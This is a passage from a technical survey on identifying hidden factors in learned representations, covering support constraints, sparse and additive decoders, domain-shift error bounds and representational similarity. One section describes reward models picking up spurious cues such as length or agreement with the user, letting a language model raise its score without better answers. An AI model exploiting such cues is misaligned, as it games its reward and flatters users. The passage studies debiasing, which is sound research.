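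Kivva and colleagues trained a mixture model ten times on handwritten digits. Between runs, the average correlation was about 0.7 for single factors and above 0.9 after a linear alignment, which fits the theory. But runs can agree without finding the true factors, and a good fit can't confirm the assumption that the decoder is piecewise linear. Any two mixture priors can produce the same data if the decoders are unrestricted, and piecewise-linear networks can approximate both decoders as closely as one likes. Under the theorem, only tiny differences in fit distinguish the two approximations. Kivva and colleagues warn that the piecewise-linear assumption may not describe real problems.

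### The edges of a square

The support of a prior is the set of factor combinations that can occur. Full support, where every combination can occur, makes it possible to use labels to rule out alternative models. If the factors have limited ranges, full support can also reveal their axes without labels.

Suppose s and v each range from −1 to 1 and every combination occurs, so the support is a square. After the 45-degree rotation, s′ and v′ each range from −1.41 to 1.41, but the support is a square standing on one corner. The combination s′ = v′ = 1.41, for example, would require v = 2, which is out of range. Requiring the support of the learned factors to be the product of their separate ranges therefore rules out this rotation. In general, a linear map turns the square into a parallelogram whose sides run in the directions of the matrix's columns. This is an upright rectangle only if every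 column lies along an axis, so the requirement allows only swaps, shifts and changes of scale.

The method still works when the factors are correlated inside the square. Suppose that 90% of the photographs lie in a narrow band around v = s and the other 10% are spread evenly over the square. A method that requires independent factors would go wrong, but this one relies on the edges of the square, which have not moved. It does need more data, because a 0.2 by 0.2 patch in the corner at s = 1 and v = −1 receives only one photograph in a thousand. The method gives no information about normally distributed factors, because they have no edges.

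*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) proposed this product shape as a criterion for learning separate factors. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) turned it into a training penalty based on the Hausdorff distance. The penalty takes all the pairs that can be formed by recombining learned values and measures how far they extend from the pairs that actually occur. In the rotated square, the recombined pair (1.41, 1.41) lies a distance of 1 from the nearest pair that occurs, while for the true factors the distance is zero. Adding the penalty to existing methods improved disentanglement by more than 60% in relative terms on common benchmarks with correlated factors.

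The product shape alone can't exclude nonlinear rivals. For instance, a swirl that turns the points near the centre of the square and leaves the edges in place maps the square to itself while mixing s and v. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) excludes such rivals by assuming that the decoder is a polynomial. With one factor z and quadratic decoders, two models agree on every photograph only if the learned factor ẑ and its square ẑ² are both polynomials of degree 2 or less in z. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be linear in z. With several factors, the same reasoning leaves only linear maps, and the square shape of the region then allows only reordering, shifting and scaling the factors.

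The polynomial assumption requires at least as many measurements as the polynomial has terms, unless most of its coefficients are zero. A degree-3 polynomial in ten factors has 286 terms. The digit model of Liu and colleagues has 150 hidden dimensions, so even a quadratic decoder would have 11,476 terms, but each image has only 784 pixels to serve as measurements.

Very little variation is enough when the learned factor has the form ŝ = as + ev + b. Ahuja and colleagues also consider a subset of the data in which s is constant and v varies, such as photographs of the same desk in different rooms. If we require ŝ to be constant on this subset, e must be zero, so ŝ does not depend on the room for any piece of furniture. A single desk suffices because e is the same for every value of s.

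The data cannot confirm that the true factors have a product-shaped range. One experiment in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* used face photographs in which moustaches and goatees appeared only on men, so some combinations were missing. A product-shaped range in the learned factors is not enough to confirm it either, because a change of coordinates can turn a narrow band into a rectangle, as it did earlier. If v ranges from 0 to 1 and s always lies within 0.1 of v, the method returns s − v and v, and neither is a function of the furniture alone.

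### Decoders with few links

A decoder can also be identifiable because each factor influences only some of the measurements. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) recovers independent factors up to order and rescaling, without an auxiliary variable, under a condition called *structural sparsity*. For each factor, there must be a group of measurements in which it is the only factor that can affect every measurement.

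For example, let x₁ depend on z₁ and z₂, x₂ on z₂ and z₃, and x₃ on z₁ and z₃. Any two measurements share exactly one factor, and the table has six marks. If a rival model replaces z₁ and z₂ with two mixtures of them, x₂ and x₃ depend on all three factors, and the table has eight marks. A learner that fits the data with as few marks as possible will therefore not select the rival. The condition can hold even when most cells have marks. It holds, for instance, when ten measurements each depend on all but one of ten factors, with a different factor missing each time, so that 90 of the 100 cells have marks. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the theorem to data with more measurements than factors, where the condition is easier to satisfy.

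For furniture and rooms, the condition requires at least one measurement that depends on the furniture but not on the room. Photographs rarely contain one. If a desk can stand anywhere in the picture, every pixel shows the desk in some photographs and the wall in others, so every cell of the table is marked.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, drop the assumption that factors are independent and study what the links between factors and measurements still determine. Given two groups of measurements, they prove that the factors influencing both groups stay separate from those influencing only one, and that the factors exclusive to one group stay separate from those exclusive to the other. From this they derive a condition, weaker than structural sparsity, for recovering every factor.

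Part of this result seems to need a further assumption. Let x₁ = s + v² and x₂ = v, so that v is the shared factor and s influences only x₁. An alternative model with ŝ = s + v and v̂ = v gives x₁ = ŝ − v̂ + v̂² and x₂ = v̂. Both models have three links and fit the same data, and the example meets the theorem's stated conditions, but ŝ depends on v as well as s. The estimate v̂ stays free of s, because mixing s into it would add a link from ŝ to x₂. Counting links therefore ensures that a factor's estimate excludes another factor only if some measurement depends on the first factor and not on the second. Structural sparsity guarantees such a measurement. Requiring ŝ and v̂ to be independent would also exclude the alternative model.

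Zheng and colleagues tested a penalty on the number of links with three kinds of image generator. On Shapes3D, the penalty raised the disentanglement score of one VAE variant from 0.48 to 0.58. On Cars3D, the score rose only from 0.135 to 0.144, and on MPI3D, the score of a diffusion-based model fell from 0.68 to 0.67. They ran each setting with three random seeds, and several of these differences are smaller than the spread between seeds.

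### Additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that each picture is a sum of separate pictures:

f(s, v) = f_S(s) + f_V(v).

The factors may be correlated, and their joint range can have almost any shape. To see why this determines the factors, let s and v be single numbers. A rival with an additive decoder must have, at every pixel, a mixed second derivative of zero with respect to ŝ and v̂. In terms of the true factors this means

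f_S″ (∂s/∂ŝ)(∂s/∂v̂) + f_S′ ∂²s/∂ŝ∂v̂ + f_V″ (∂v/∂ŝ)(∂v/∂v̂) + f_V′ ∂²v/∂ŝ∂v̂ = 0.

Each pixel gives one equation, and all pixels share the same four unknowns (the two products and the two mixed derivatives). If f_S′, f_S″, f_V′ and f_V″ are linearly independent as vectors over the pixels, all four unknowns are zero, and s can depend on only one of the rival's factors at each point. Hyvärinen and colleagues made the same argument with environments instead of pixels. Five furniture factors and five room factors require at least 40 pixels. Linear decoders fail the independence condition because their second derivatives are zero.

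The result holds at each point, and it extends to the whole domain if, in addition, f_S and f_V are injective and the support is connected. If all desks stand in workspaces and all beds in bedrooms, the support consists of two separate regions, and one learned factor could encode the furniture in the first region and the room in the second. When all the assumptions hold, a model recovers s as a block, but which learned block corresponds to s remains undetermined.

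Additivity also determines what photographs of unseen combinations look like. The learned parts match the true ones up to a constant that one part adds and the other subtracts, so their sum is correct for any furniture and any room that each occurred somewhere in training. In the simplest case,

f(desk, bedroom) = f(desk, workspace) + f(bed, bedroom) − f(bed, workspace).

Lachapelle and colleagues call this *Cartesian-product extrapolation*. In the earlier domain where v stayed within 0.1 of s, a series of such steps leads from the usual rooms to the photograph with s = 0.2 and v = 0.9, which the labels did not determine. Recovering the factors alone does not guarantee this extrapolation, because two unrestricted decoders can agree on every training combination and differ on others.

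One experiment tested this on pictures of two balls whose heights were the hidden factors. The training pictures never showed both balls in the upper half. The scores, averaged over ten runs, measure how well the learned factors match the true ones, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Test pictures | Additive decoder | Unrestricted decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations seen in training | 91.5 | 70.6 |
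| Both balls in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |

The additive decoder could draw both balls high up, but the unrestricted one could not. In another experiment, where the balls also moved sideways and their positions depended on each other, the additive decoder scored 99.9 and the unrestricted one scored 78.1.

For the experiments with sideways movement, Lachapelle and colleagues removed every picture in which one ball covered the other, because an additive decoder can't represent this. Ordinary photographs also violate additivity, since a desk hides the wall behind it. A researcher can detect such violations because an additive decoder will reconstruct the training photographs poorly. Good reconstruction is weaker evidence, because if the picture were a sum of one part that depends on s + v and another that depends on s − v, an additive model would fit perfectly and learn those two mixtures.

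### Diverse influence

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) allows every factor to influence every measurement and requires neither independence nor additivity. Each measurement's derivatives with respect to s and v are the coordinates of a point. The points must all lie in a diamond around the origin and spread out enough that the region they enclose contains the largest ellipse that fits in the diamond. Each factor must therefore dominate at least two measurements, one that rises with it and one that falls, so n factors need at least 2n measurements.

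Among all models that reconstruct the data, Nguyen and Fu choose the one with the largest determinant of JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives. They also limit the sum of the absolute derivatives in each row of J. If this limit is 1 and four measurements have the derivatives (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the determinant is 4. After the 45-degree rotation, every row has two entries of size 0.71, which add up to 1.41. Shrinking them to meet the limit lowers the determinant to 1. When the condition holds at every combination of factors, the best model recovers the factors up to their order and a one-to-one change of scale for each.

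The condition excludes some common factors. A lamp that lights the whole room makes every pixel brighter and none darker, so its influence is not diverse in this sense. A simulation with three factors shows that the condition also requires many measurements. The scores are R² values averaged over ten trials.

| Measurements | Diverse influence | Sparse influence | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
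| 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

With few measurements, the sparsity penalty did better. It did much worse on simulated single-cell data. There, the measurements were the activity of 178 genes, and the hidden factors were the concentrations of five transcription factors, proteins that turn genes up or down. Nguyen and Fu took the network of influences from published experiments on mice. Their method reached an average correlation of about 1 with the true concentrations, compared with 0.66 for the sparse method and 0.57 for a plain autoencoder. A single transcription factor can influence many genes, so a model that favours few links makes the wrong assumption.

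Nguyen and Fu could not verify their condition on these data. They argue that it roughly holds because transcription factors activate some genes and repress others. They also tuned the methods on validation data with known factors, which a laboratory studying real cells would not have.

### Causal minimality in image generators

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, extend the idea of few links to concepts at several levels. They start from *causal minimality*, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. In their model, a text prompt governs abstract visual concepts, these govern more detailed ones, and the most detailed concepts determine the image. For example, the high-level concept "bicycle" restricts how wheels, frame and handlebars can be arranged.

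Their main condition resembles structural sparsity. Each detailed concept must be the only one that some set of higher-level concepts has in common. A higher-level concept with n components must also take at least n + 1 values that affect its components in sufficiently different ways. If the learned model has no more links than the true one, every concept at every level is recoverable up to order and rescaling. The proof works from the top down, starting with the text as an auxiliary variable that identifies blocks of abstract concepts. The overlaps between blocks isolate single concepts, and each recovered level then serves as the auxiliary variable for the next.

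So this theorem still requires variation, but in the text and the concepts. If knights and horses always appear together, the model learns them as one concept. Separating them takes pictures of a knight without a horse or a horse without a knight, the same counterexamples that the labels required.

Kong and colleagues applied the theory to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a network's internal state with a few active features, at three noise levels. For a picture of a cat, a feature at the noisiest level covered the whole face, while features at the least noisy level covered the eyes or the mouth. On a measure of perceptual distance, switching off the strongest feature changed the picture by 0.22 at the noisiest level, 0.02 at the middle level and 0.002 at the least noisy level. The graph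 of concepts was too dense to interpret without a sparsity constraint, and it could not explain the picture when the constraint was too strong.

These results show that the features are useful for editing, but not that the model recovered the true concepts behind the images, because nobody knows what those concepts are. The theorem also limits the links between levels, whereas the method uses a sparse autoencoder, which limits how many features are active in each image. When Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of sparsity on benchmarks with known factors, limiting the links usually worked better.

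### Counting the hidden factors

Most of the theorems assume that the number of hidden factors is known. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate it. The method uses two groups of measurements, A and B, that are connected only through hidden factors. It forms the matrix of mixed second derivatives of log p(A, B), with a row for each measurement in A and a column for each in B. Under the paper's assumptions, the rank of this matrix equals the smallest number of hidden factors that accounts for the connection. If the furniture alone connects the groups, and s is a single number, every row is a multiple of every other row. With a second connecting factor, this is no longer true.

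The main assumption is that, for a fixed measurement, the slope of its log-density changes linearly with the hidden factors. This can hold for nonlinear measurements, and Li and colleagues bound the error when it holds only approximately. They estimate the density by smoothing over the data points, which is practical for small groups of measurements but not for thousands of pixels. Replacing s and v with any invertible mixture of the two leaves the rank unchanged, so the test can detect a model with too few factors but not one with the wrong factors.

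## Does recovering the semantic factor improve prediction in a new domain?

People who train a classifier usually care more about how well it labels photographs from a new domain than about its hidden factors. Suppose a model is trained on a catalogue in which desks stand in workspaces, and then has to label photographs of student flats, where most desks stand in bedrooms. Liu and colleagues proved a bound on the model's error in this situation when it is given no information about the new domain. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a model that is also given unlabelled photographs from the new domain makes the best possible predictions there.

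### What stays fixed between domains

Both results assume the *causal invariance principle*, under which the decoder f, the labelling function g and the noise are the same in every domain and only the prior p(s, v) changes. A desk in a bedroom looks the same and gets the same label in the catalogue and in the flats, but it is rare in one and common in the other.

Many other methods keep the encoder fixed instead, so that a photograph gets the same factors in every domain. The two assumptions agree if each photograph can come from only one combination of factors. Otherwise the right inference depends on the prior, because p(s, v | x) is proportional to p(s, v) p(x | s, v). For example, a dark photograph of a bedroom might show a shape that could equally well be a desk or a bed. If beds make up 90% of the furniture in the catalogue's bedrooms but half of it in the flats' bedrooms, the probability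 that the shape is a bed is 90% in the catalogue and 50% in the flats.

### The error bound

Let p be the training prior and p̃ the prior in the new domain, both in the learned model's coordinates. Let E[y|x] be the learned model's prediction and Ẽ[y|x] the best prediction for someone who knows p̃. Theorem 6 of Liu and colleagues states that, for a semantic-identified model and up to smaller terms in the noise,

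average of |E[y|x] − Ẽ[y|x]|² ≤ σ⁴ b_f⁴ b_g² D,

D = average of |∇ log p̃ − ∇ log p|²,

where both averages are over the new domain.

- σ² is the total noise variance. If it halves, the bound falls to a quarter. Without noise, each photograph determines its own factors and the prior has no influence.
- b_f and b_g are, as before, the largest slopes of f⁻¹ and g.
- D is the Fisher divergence between the priors. It is zero if they are equal, and infinite if the new domain contains combinations that the training domain excludes.

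The bound follows from the expansion of E[y|x] in the proof for vanishing noise. Only the term E[(μ·∇log r)(μ·∇G)] in that expansion depends on the prior. The two domains share f and g, so subtracting one expansion from the other cancels all the other terms. The remaining difference is at most σ² b_f² b_g |∇ log p̃ − ∇ log p| for each photograph. Squaring this and averaging over photographs gives the theorem.

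### When an independent prior helps

Let s and v be normal with variance 1, with correlation ρ in training and r in the new domain. Then

D = (r − ρ)² · [1/((1 + r)(1 + ρ)²) + 1/((1 − r)(1 − ρ)²)].

At ρ = 0.9 the last denominator contains (1 − ρ)² = 0.01, because the training prior is a narrow ridge. A desk in a bedroom lies far from the crest of that ridge, where log p is steep.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose training the model on the correlated data with a correlated prior, then replacing that prior with p(s)p(v) for prediction. The new prior keeps how common each piece of furniture and each room is, but ignores which go together. This corresponds to setting ρ = 0 in the formula.

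| Correlation in the new domain | D with the training prior (ρ = 0.9) | D with an independent prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 81.2 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 179.5 | 8.5 |

The independent prior gives the smaller D when the new correlation is below about 0.81. It does worse only if the correlation in the new domain is close to the training correlation or stronger.

How much this matters depends on the noise. Suppose a photograph consists of the measurements s and v plus noise, and let g(s) = 2s, so that the noiseless scores have variance 4. With noise variance 0.005 per measurement and a new correlation of −0.9, the training prior's predictions have a mean squared difference of 0.008 from the best ones, below the theorem's bound of 0.072. The independent prior reduces the difference to 0.0004, but both differences are negligible compared with a variance of 4. With noise variance 0.5, the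 difference is 2.3 for the training prior and 0.4 for the independent prior, and the bound of 718 is too large to be useful. If the correlation stays at 0.9, the independent prior's difference is still 0.4, while the training prior's is zero. So the independent prior helps most when photographs are noisy and the correlation may weaken or reverse.

Replacing the learned prior with the product of its marginals also needs more than semantic-identification to improve prediction, because semantic-identification allows the learned v̂ to depend on the semantic factor s, here the furniture. At a training correlation of 0.9, a model may learn ŝ = s and v̂ = (v − 0.9s)/√0.19. These factors are already independent, so the replacement changes nothing and the model makes the same errors as with the training prior. A model that learns ŝ = s and v̂ = v fits the training data equally well and gets the full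 benefit, so the data do not determine which of the two a network learns.

### Learning the new prior from unlabelled photographs

Theorem 7 covers *domain adaptation*, where the learner also has unlabelled photographs from the new domain. The learner keeps the model's decoder and labelling function and fits only a new prior. If the model is semantic-identified and the new prior reproduces the distribution of the new photographs exactly, the model's predictions equal Ẽ[y|x] for every photograph that occurs in the new domain.

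The proof reuses the deconvolution argument:

1. Both models give the same distribution of new photographs, so removing the noise gives the same density r̃ of noiseless ones. The fitted prior is therefore the true new prior in the learned model's coordinates.
2. Identification in the training domain has already shown that G = G′, so both models assign the same expected label to every noiseless photograph.
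3. Both therefore give the same blurred product of G and r̃, and dividing it by p̃(x) gives the same prediction.

The result contains no term for the divergence between priors, so it still holds even if the correlation reverses completely. The theorem also holds for a model whose v̂ contains some of the furniture, since the fitted prior adjusts to the model's coordinates.

Prediction in the new domain still depends on the training domain having full support. In the earlier example, where rooms stayed close to the usual, a rival model could fit all the training data and still give an unusual photograph a score of 1.0 instead of 0.4. Unlabelled photographs from the new domain would not correct that score. *Understanding Catastrophic Interference* (2025) similarly notes that methods using an auxiliary variable need several distributions with overlapping supports, including the target domain's.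 Unlabelled photographs also cannot reveal a change in g, such as annotators in the new domain calling small desks "tables".

### Results on digits and photographs

Liu and colleagues tested their model on three main image collections. They chose all settings using held-out images from the training domain and no labels from the test domain.

Shifted-MNIST contains handwritten 0s and 1s. In the training set, the 0s are shifted about five pixels to one side and the 1s about five pixels to the other, with a standard deviation of one pixel, so position predicts the digit. In one test set the digits are not shifted, and in another they are shifted at random around the centre. On ImageCLEF-DA, the model trains on one photograph collection and is tested on another. On PACS, it trains on three of the four image styles, pooled into one domain, and is tested on the fourth.

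The table gives accuracy in per cent. The ImageCLEF-DA and PACS figures are averages over four tasks each. The "undivided" model is an ablation that treats s and v as a single factor, any part of which may influence the label.

| Test images | Standard training | Undivided model | Separate s and v | Independent prior | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unmoved | 42.9 | 53.0 | 81.4 | 82.6 | 97.6 |
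| Digits, random shifts | 47.8 | 54.8 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 72.0 |
| ImageCLEF-DA | 78.9 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 88.2 |

Models trained the standard way do worse than guessing on both digit test sets because they rely on position. Earlier adaptation methods, which make the encoder's outputs look alike in both domains, scored only 40% to 42% on the unmoved digits because this alignment strengthened the misleading feature.

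The independent prior adds between 0.2 and 1.2 points in every row, which is less than the variation between training runs on the digits. This fits the theory, because the prior should hardly matter for clear images like these.

On PACS, the gain over standard training comes mostly from cartoons, where accuracy rises from 77.9% to 84.6% with the independent prior. Accuracy on photographs stays at 97.8%. The overall gain over standard training is 2.3 points on PACS and 4.9 on ImageCLEF-DA. The method's lead over the best other adaptation method is about 0.9 points on PACS and 0.2 on ImageCLEF-DA, and only this comparison fits Liu and colleagues' view that PACS suits their method better.

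### Results with several environments

Sun and colleagues tested their Latent Causal Invariant Model, which learns from several labelled environments, on three image collections. From *NICO* they used photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow. For *Colored MNIST* they split the digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 and coloured them so that colour matched the group in 95% of the images in one environment and 99% in the other. *ADNI* contains brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. Its two environments differ by age in one test and by level of the biomarker tau in another.

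To label a new image, the model searches for the values of s and v whose decoded image matches it best, then predicts from s alone. This method relies on the decoder being the same in every domain, which follows from the causal invariance principle. Accuracy is again in per cent.

| Method | NICO, 8 environments | NICO, 14 environments | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.3 | 59.3 | 91.9 |
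| Undivided model | 60.4 | 64.3 | 93.6 |
| Separate s and v | 63.2 | 66.4 | 96.6 |

Separating the factors adds two to three points in each column. The gain is smaller on the brain scans, where accuracy rises from 62.7% to 63.8% when the environments differ by age and from 66.6% to 67.3% when they differ by tau. The NICO scores are low for a choice between two animals, and they vary by about two points between runs.

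The usual version of Colored MNIST also flips a quarter of the labels, which makes colour a better predictor than shape in training. Sun and colleagues left the label flipping out of their main test because the digit would then no longer be the cause of the label. Standard training reaches 91.9% on their version, which shows that it is easier.

They also made 120 composite pictures, each with the animal from one photograph and the scene from another. This is the most direct test of whether a model ignores the surroundings. Their model got 55% right, and the other methods got 49% to 50%. With 120 pictures, random guessing would vary by about 4.6 points, so 55% is close to chance.

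### Does identification explain the gains?

The undivided model is not guaranteed to recover s, so comparing it with the separated model gives the best available estimate of what separation contributes. On the unmoved digits, separation adds 28 points. On ImageCLEF-DA and PACS it adds less than half a point, while the undivided model beats standard training by 4.2 and 1.8 points respectively. Most of the improvement on photographs therefore comes from something the two generative models share, perhaps the need to reconstruct the image as well as predict its label. Part of the improvement may also reflect the baseline, because Liu and colleagues copied the standard-training results for both collections from earlier papers.

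The large gain on the digits is hard to explain for a different reason. An unmoved digit lies five standard deviations from the average position of either class, so one would expect none among the roughly 12,700 training images. A rule that uses only position therefore fits every training label. The normal distribution gives the missing images a positive density, so the theorem could apply with unlimited data, but the theorem can't explain what a network learned from this sample. Something else must have favoured shape over position, such as the network's design or the reconstruction of the image.

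Adaptation probably helps for a related reason: it also trains the shared decoder on the unmoved digits, which the training domain lacks. The theory attributes the benefit to the new prior, but the prior should matter little for clear images. With the undivided model, adaptation reached 78.0% on average with a spread of 27 points between runs, so the model apparently recovered the digit in some runs but not in others.

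*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) summarises several later benchmarks in which standard training often does about as well as methods built for new domains, when researchers choose the settings of every method carefully. It also cites a study of 16 tabular datasets in which models that used all the available variables predicted better in new domains than models restricted to the causal ones.

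Their explanation is a hidden variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome and whose distribution differs between environments. Suppose a subsidy u leads people to buy better furniture and also lowers its price. Let quality be s = u + e, where e has variance 1, and let the price be y = 2s − 3u. Within each region, where u is fixed, the price rises by 2 for each unit of quality. If u has variance 4 across regions, a regression of price on quality in the pooled data has a slope of −0.4. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, methods designed to find invariant relationships also got the sign wrong. Adding summary statistics of each environment, such as the mean of the inputs, corrected the sign.

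In this example, p(y | s) differs between regions, which violates the causal invariance principle. This problem is less likely with a label such as "desk", which an annotator bases on the object alone, than with a price or a medical diagnosis.

Another recent paper, by Ng and colleagues on multi-source domain adaptation, lets more than the prior change. It keeps the decoder fixed but lets the processes that generate each hidden factor and the label differ between domains. The label may also influence some of the factors. For example, a horse's head helps determine the label "horse", while a saddle is present because there is a horse.

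They prove that recovering all the factors relevant to the label as one block is often not enough. Suppose that horses become rarer in the new domain, and that horses look the same as before. A classifier trained on the whole block would then need different probabilities, but without labels it can't tell which parts of the block are causes of the label and which are effects. The solution is to recover three blocks, the causes z_c, the effects z_e and the other causes of those effects z_o. The prediction in the new domain is then

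p̃(y | x) ∝ p̃(z_e | y, z_o) · p̃(y | z_c).

The learner can estimate both factors from unlabelled photographs if domains differ along few dimensions and there are enough labelled domains to learn how they differ. The semantic factor in Liu and colleagues' model contains only causes of the label, so their single block is enough under their assumptions.

The measured improvement is small. Averaged over the four test domains, Ng and colleagues' method scored 93.7% on PACS, against 93.5% for the best earlier method. The same average on Office-Home, a set of pictures of household objects, was 77.3%, against 76.2%. With all its generative parts removed, the method still scored 75.9% on Office-Home, well above the 68.8% of standard training. Standard training on PACS scored 76.6% in Ng and colleagues' comparison but 85.7% in Liu and colleagues', so the choice of network and settings can matter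 far more than the choice between the best methods.

### Reward models that learn spurious cues

The same ideas apply to text. Developers of language models train a *reward model* to score responses as human judges would, and then train the language model to obtain high scores. The reward model's training data are pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the reward model predicts that the judge prefers the first response with probability 1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)).

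Judges' preferences may correlate with features they do not care about, such as length, certain keywords or agreement with the user's opinion. If a reward model learns such a cue, the language model can raise its score without writing better responses. In their paper on debiasing reward models, Ng and colleagues treat the cue as part of the variation factor v and aim to base the reward on the semantic factor s alone.

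Their main theorem assumes that the learner observes an auxiliary variable u that stands for the cue, for example whether a response opens by agreeing with the user. By definition, s contains the factors that are independent of u, and v contains the rest. The theorem shows that s is block-identifiable if the distribution of the factors changes enough with u (the domain variability condition). Two values of u suffice, and s may influence v, but the difficulties with unpaired data from two environments apply here too. Also, if longer answers really do tend to be more informative, defining s to exclude everything that depends on length excludes part of their quality.

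A second theorem needs no observed cue. It assumes several judges, each of whom bases the reward on a weighted sum of some of the factors, and it requires the judges' weights to vary in as many independent directions as there are factors. It shows that the factors all judges share can then be recovered. If one judge values accuracy and length and another values accuracy and politeness, the shared factor is accuracy. If every judge likes long answers, length counts as semantic.

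In the experiments, the cue u is observed. A VAE built on BERT and GPT-2, two small language models from 2019, splits each text into a semantic factor ŝ and a variation factor v̂, with a penalty for dependence between ŝ and u. A separate network then learns the reward from ŝ. On artificial data with two values of u, the average R² between the true and learned semantic factors was 0.83.

For text, the team added cues to the training data and varied their strength in the tests. In one task, the words "Yes, you are right" usually appeared in the preferred response. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy over all strengths of the cue.

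| Reward model | Agreement cue | Colour and size cue |
|---|---|---|
| Based on ŝ | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| With a penalty for dependence on the cue | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the first task, the model based on ŝ stayed within 0.05 accuracy of a model trained on data without the planted cue. Its accuracy of 0.63 is therefore low mainly because the task was hard for these small models.

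In the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on ŝ and v̂ together reached a lowest accuracy of 0.55, so most of the gain over 0.31 again did not require separating the factors. Separating them had a larger effect on the bias. The measured dependence of the reward scores on the planted concepts, where 0 means no dependence, was 0.42 for the model trained on both factors and 0.15 for the model trained on ŝ alone.

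## Do trained models meet the conditions of the theorems?

Nearly every theorem so far compares two models that give exactly the same distribution of data, and assumes that the real decoder and prior are among the candidates. Trained models fit a finite sample imperfectly, and no one can be sure that the candidates include the real decoder and prior. Even Theorem 17 of Liu and colleagues, which allows for noise in the photographs, requires two models with the same p(x, y). How much a small violation matters depends on the theorem.

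### Classifiers that agree on every prediction

An ordinary classifier shows the problem in its simplest form. A network turns an input x into M numbers, its representation φ(x). Each label y has a vector w_y of M weights, and

p(y | x) = exp(φ(x)·w_y) / Σ_y′ exp(φ(x)·w_y′).

Language models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) have the same form, with tokens as labels. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that for a large family of such models, the predictions determine the representation up to a linear map.

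The proof resembles the one for environments. Pick a reference label y₀ and subtract:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = φ(x)·(w_y − w_y₀).

The sum in the denominator cancels. If a second model with φ′ and w′ gives the same probabilities, the right-hand sides of the two models are equal. Write the differences w_y − w_y₀ for M labels as the columns of a matrix L. Then Lᵀφ(x) = L′ᵀφ′(x), and if L is invertible,

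φ(x) = A φ′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The *diversity condition* requires M + 1 labels such that subtracting one label's weight vector from the other M gives linearly independent vectors, which makes L invertible. It also requires M + 1 inputs whose representations have the same property, which makes A invertible.

The theorem is about agreement between models. Reizinger and colleagues could connect the representation to the true factors only by making further assumptions about how the data arise.

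### Classifiers that almost agree

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that the conclusion can fail completely when the predictions are only nearly equal. They measured the difference between two models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence per example, in nats, for one model against the other. Their construction has three steps:

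1. Give all the label vectors the same length ρ but different directions, and place each input's representation closest to the vector of its most likely label.
2. Build a second model by permuting the label vectors. Move each cluster of representations along with the vector of its label.
3. Increase ρ. Both models then give the most likely label a probability close to 1, so the divergence goes to zero. The representations stay where they are, and for a suitable permutation no linear map connects them.

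Suppose one classifier places desks, tables, beds and sofas at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle of radius 1, and a second swaps the positions of tables and beds. A linear map keeps opposite points opposite. Desks are opposite beds in the first model and opposite tables in the second, so no linear map connects the two. With ρ = 10, both models give the right label a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence between them is about 0.00045 nats per photograph. Telling them apart at average odds of 20 to 1 would take about 6,600 photographs.

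The swapped model still classifies well, because each kind of furniture keeps its own cluster. But it would mislead someone who relied on the geometry, for example by treating the direction from desks to beds as meaningful. A model can also make near-perfect predictions while its representations vary with the room. If a change of room turned each representation by up to 20 degrees around the circle, the right label would still get a probability of at least 99.7%.

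In a simulation of the construction, Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a similarity score that equals 1 for linearly related representations never rose above 0.001.

They also trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with two-dimensional representations. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but the similarity score was 0.55. This pair shows that equally good classifiers can have different representations, but their predictions were not nearly equal, since the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1 nats.

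KL divergence misses such differences because it gives little weight to unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance, which compares the log-probabilities of all labels after dividing each by how much it varies. If this distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 is best. The bound is informative only if 2Mε is below 1. With M = 2, this requires ε below 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. With M = 1,000, it requires ε below 0.0005.

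### Do language models satisfy the diversity condition?

Trained models can have enough labels to meet the condition. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 50,000 tokens, which serve as its labels, and representations of at most a few thousand dimensions, so it has far more than the required M + 1 labels. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) states the same condition for language models in general and uses it, along with other assumptions, to link their representations to human-interpretable concepts.

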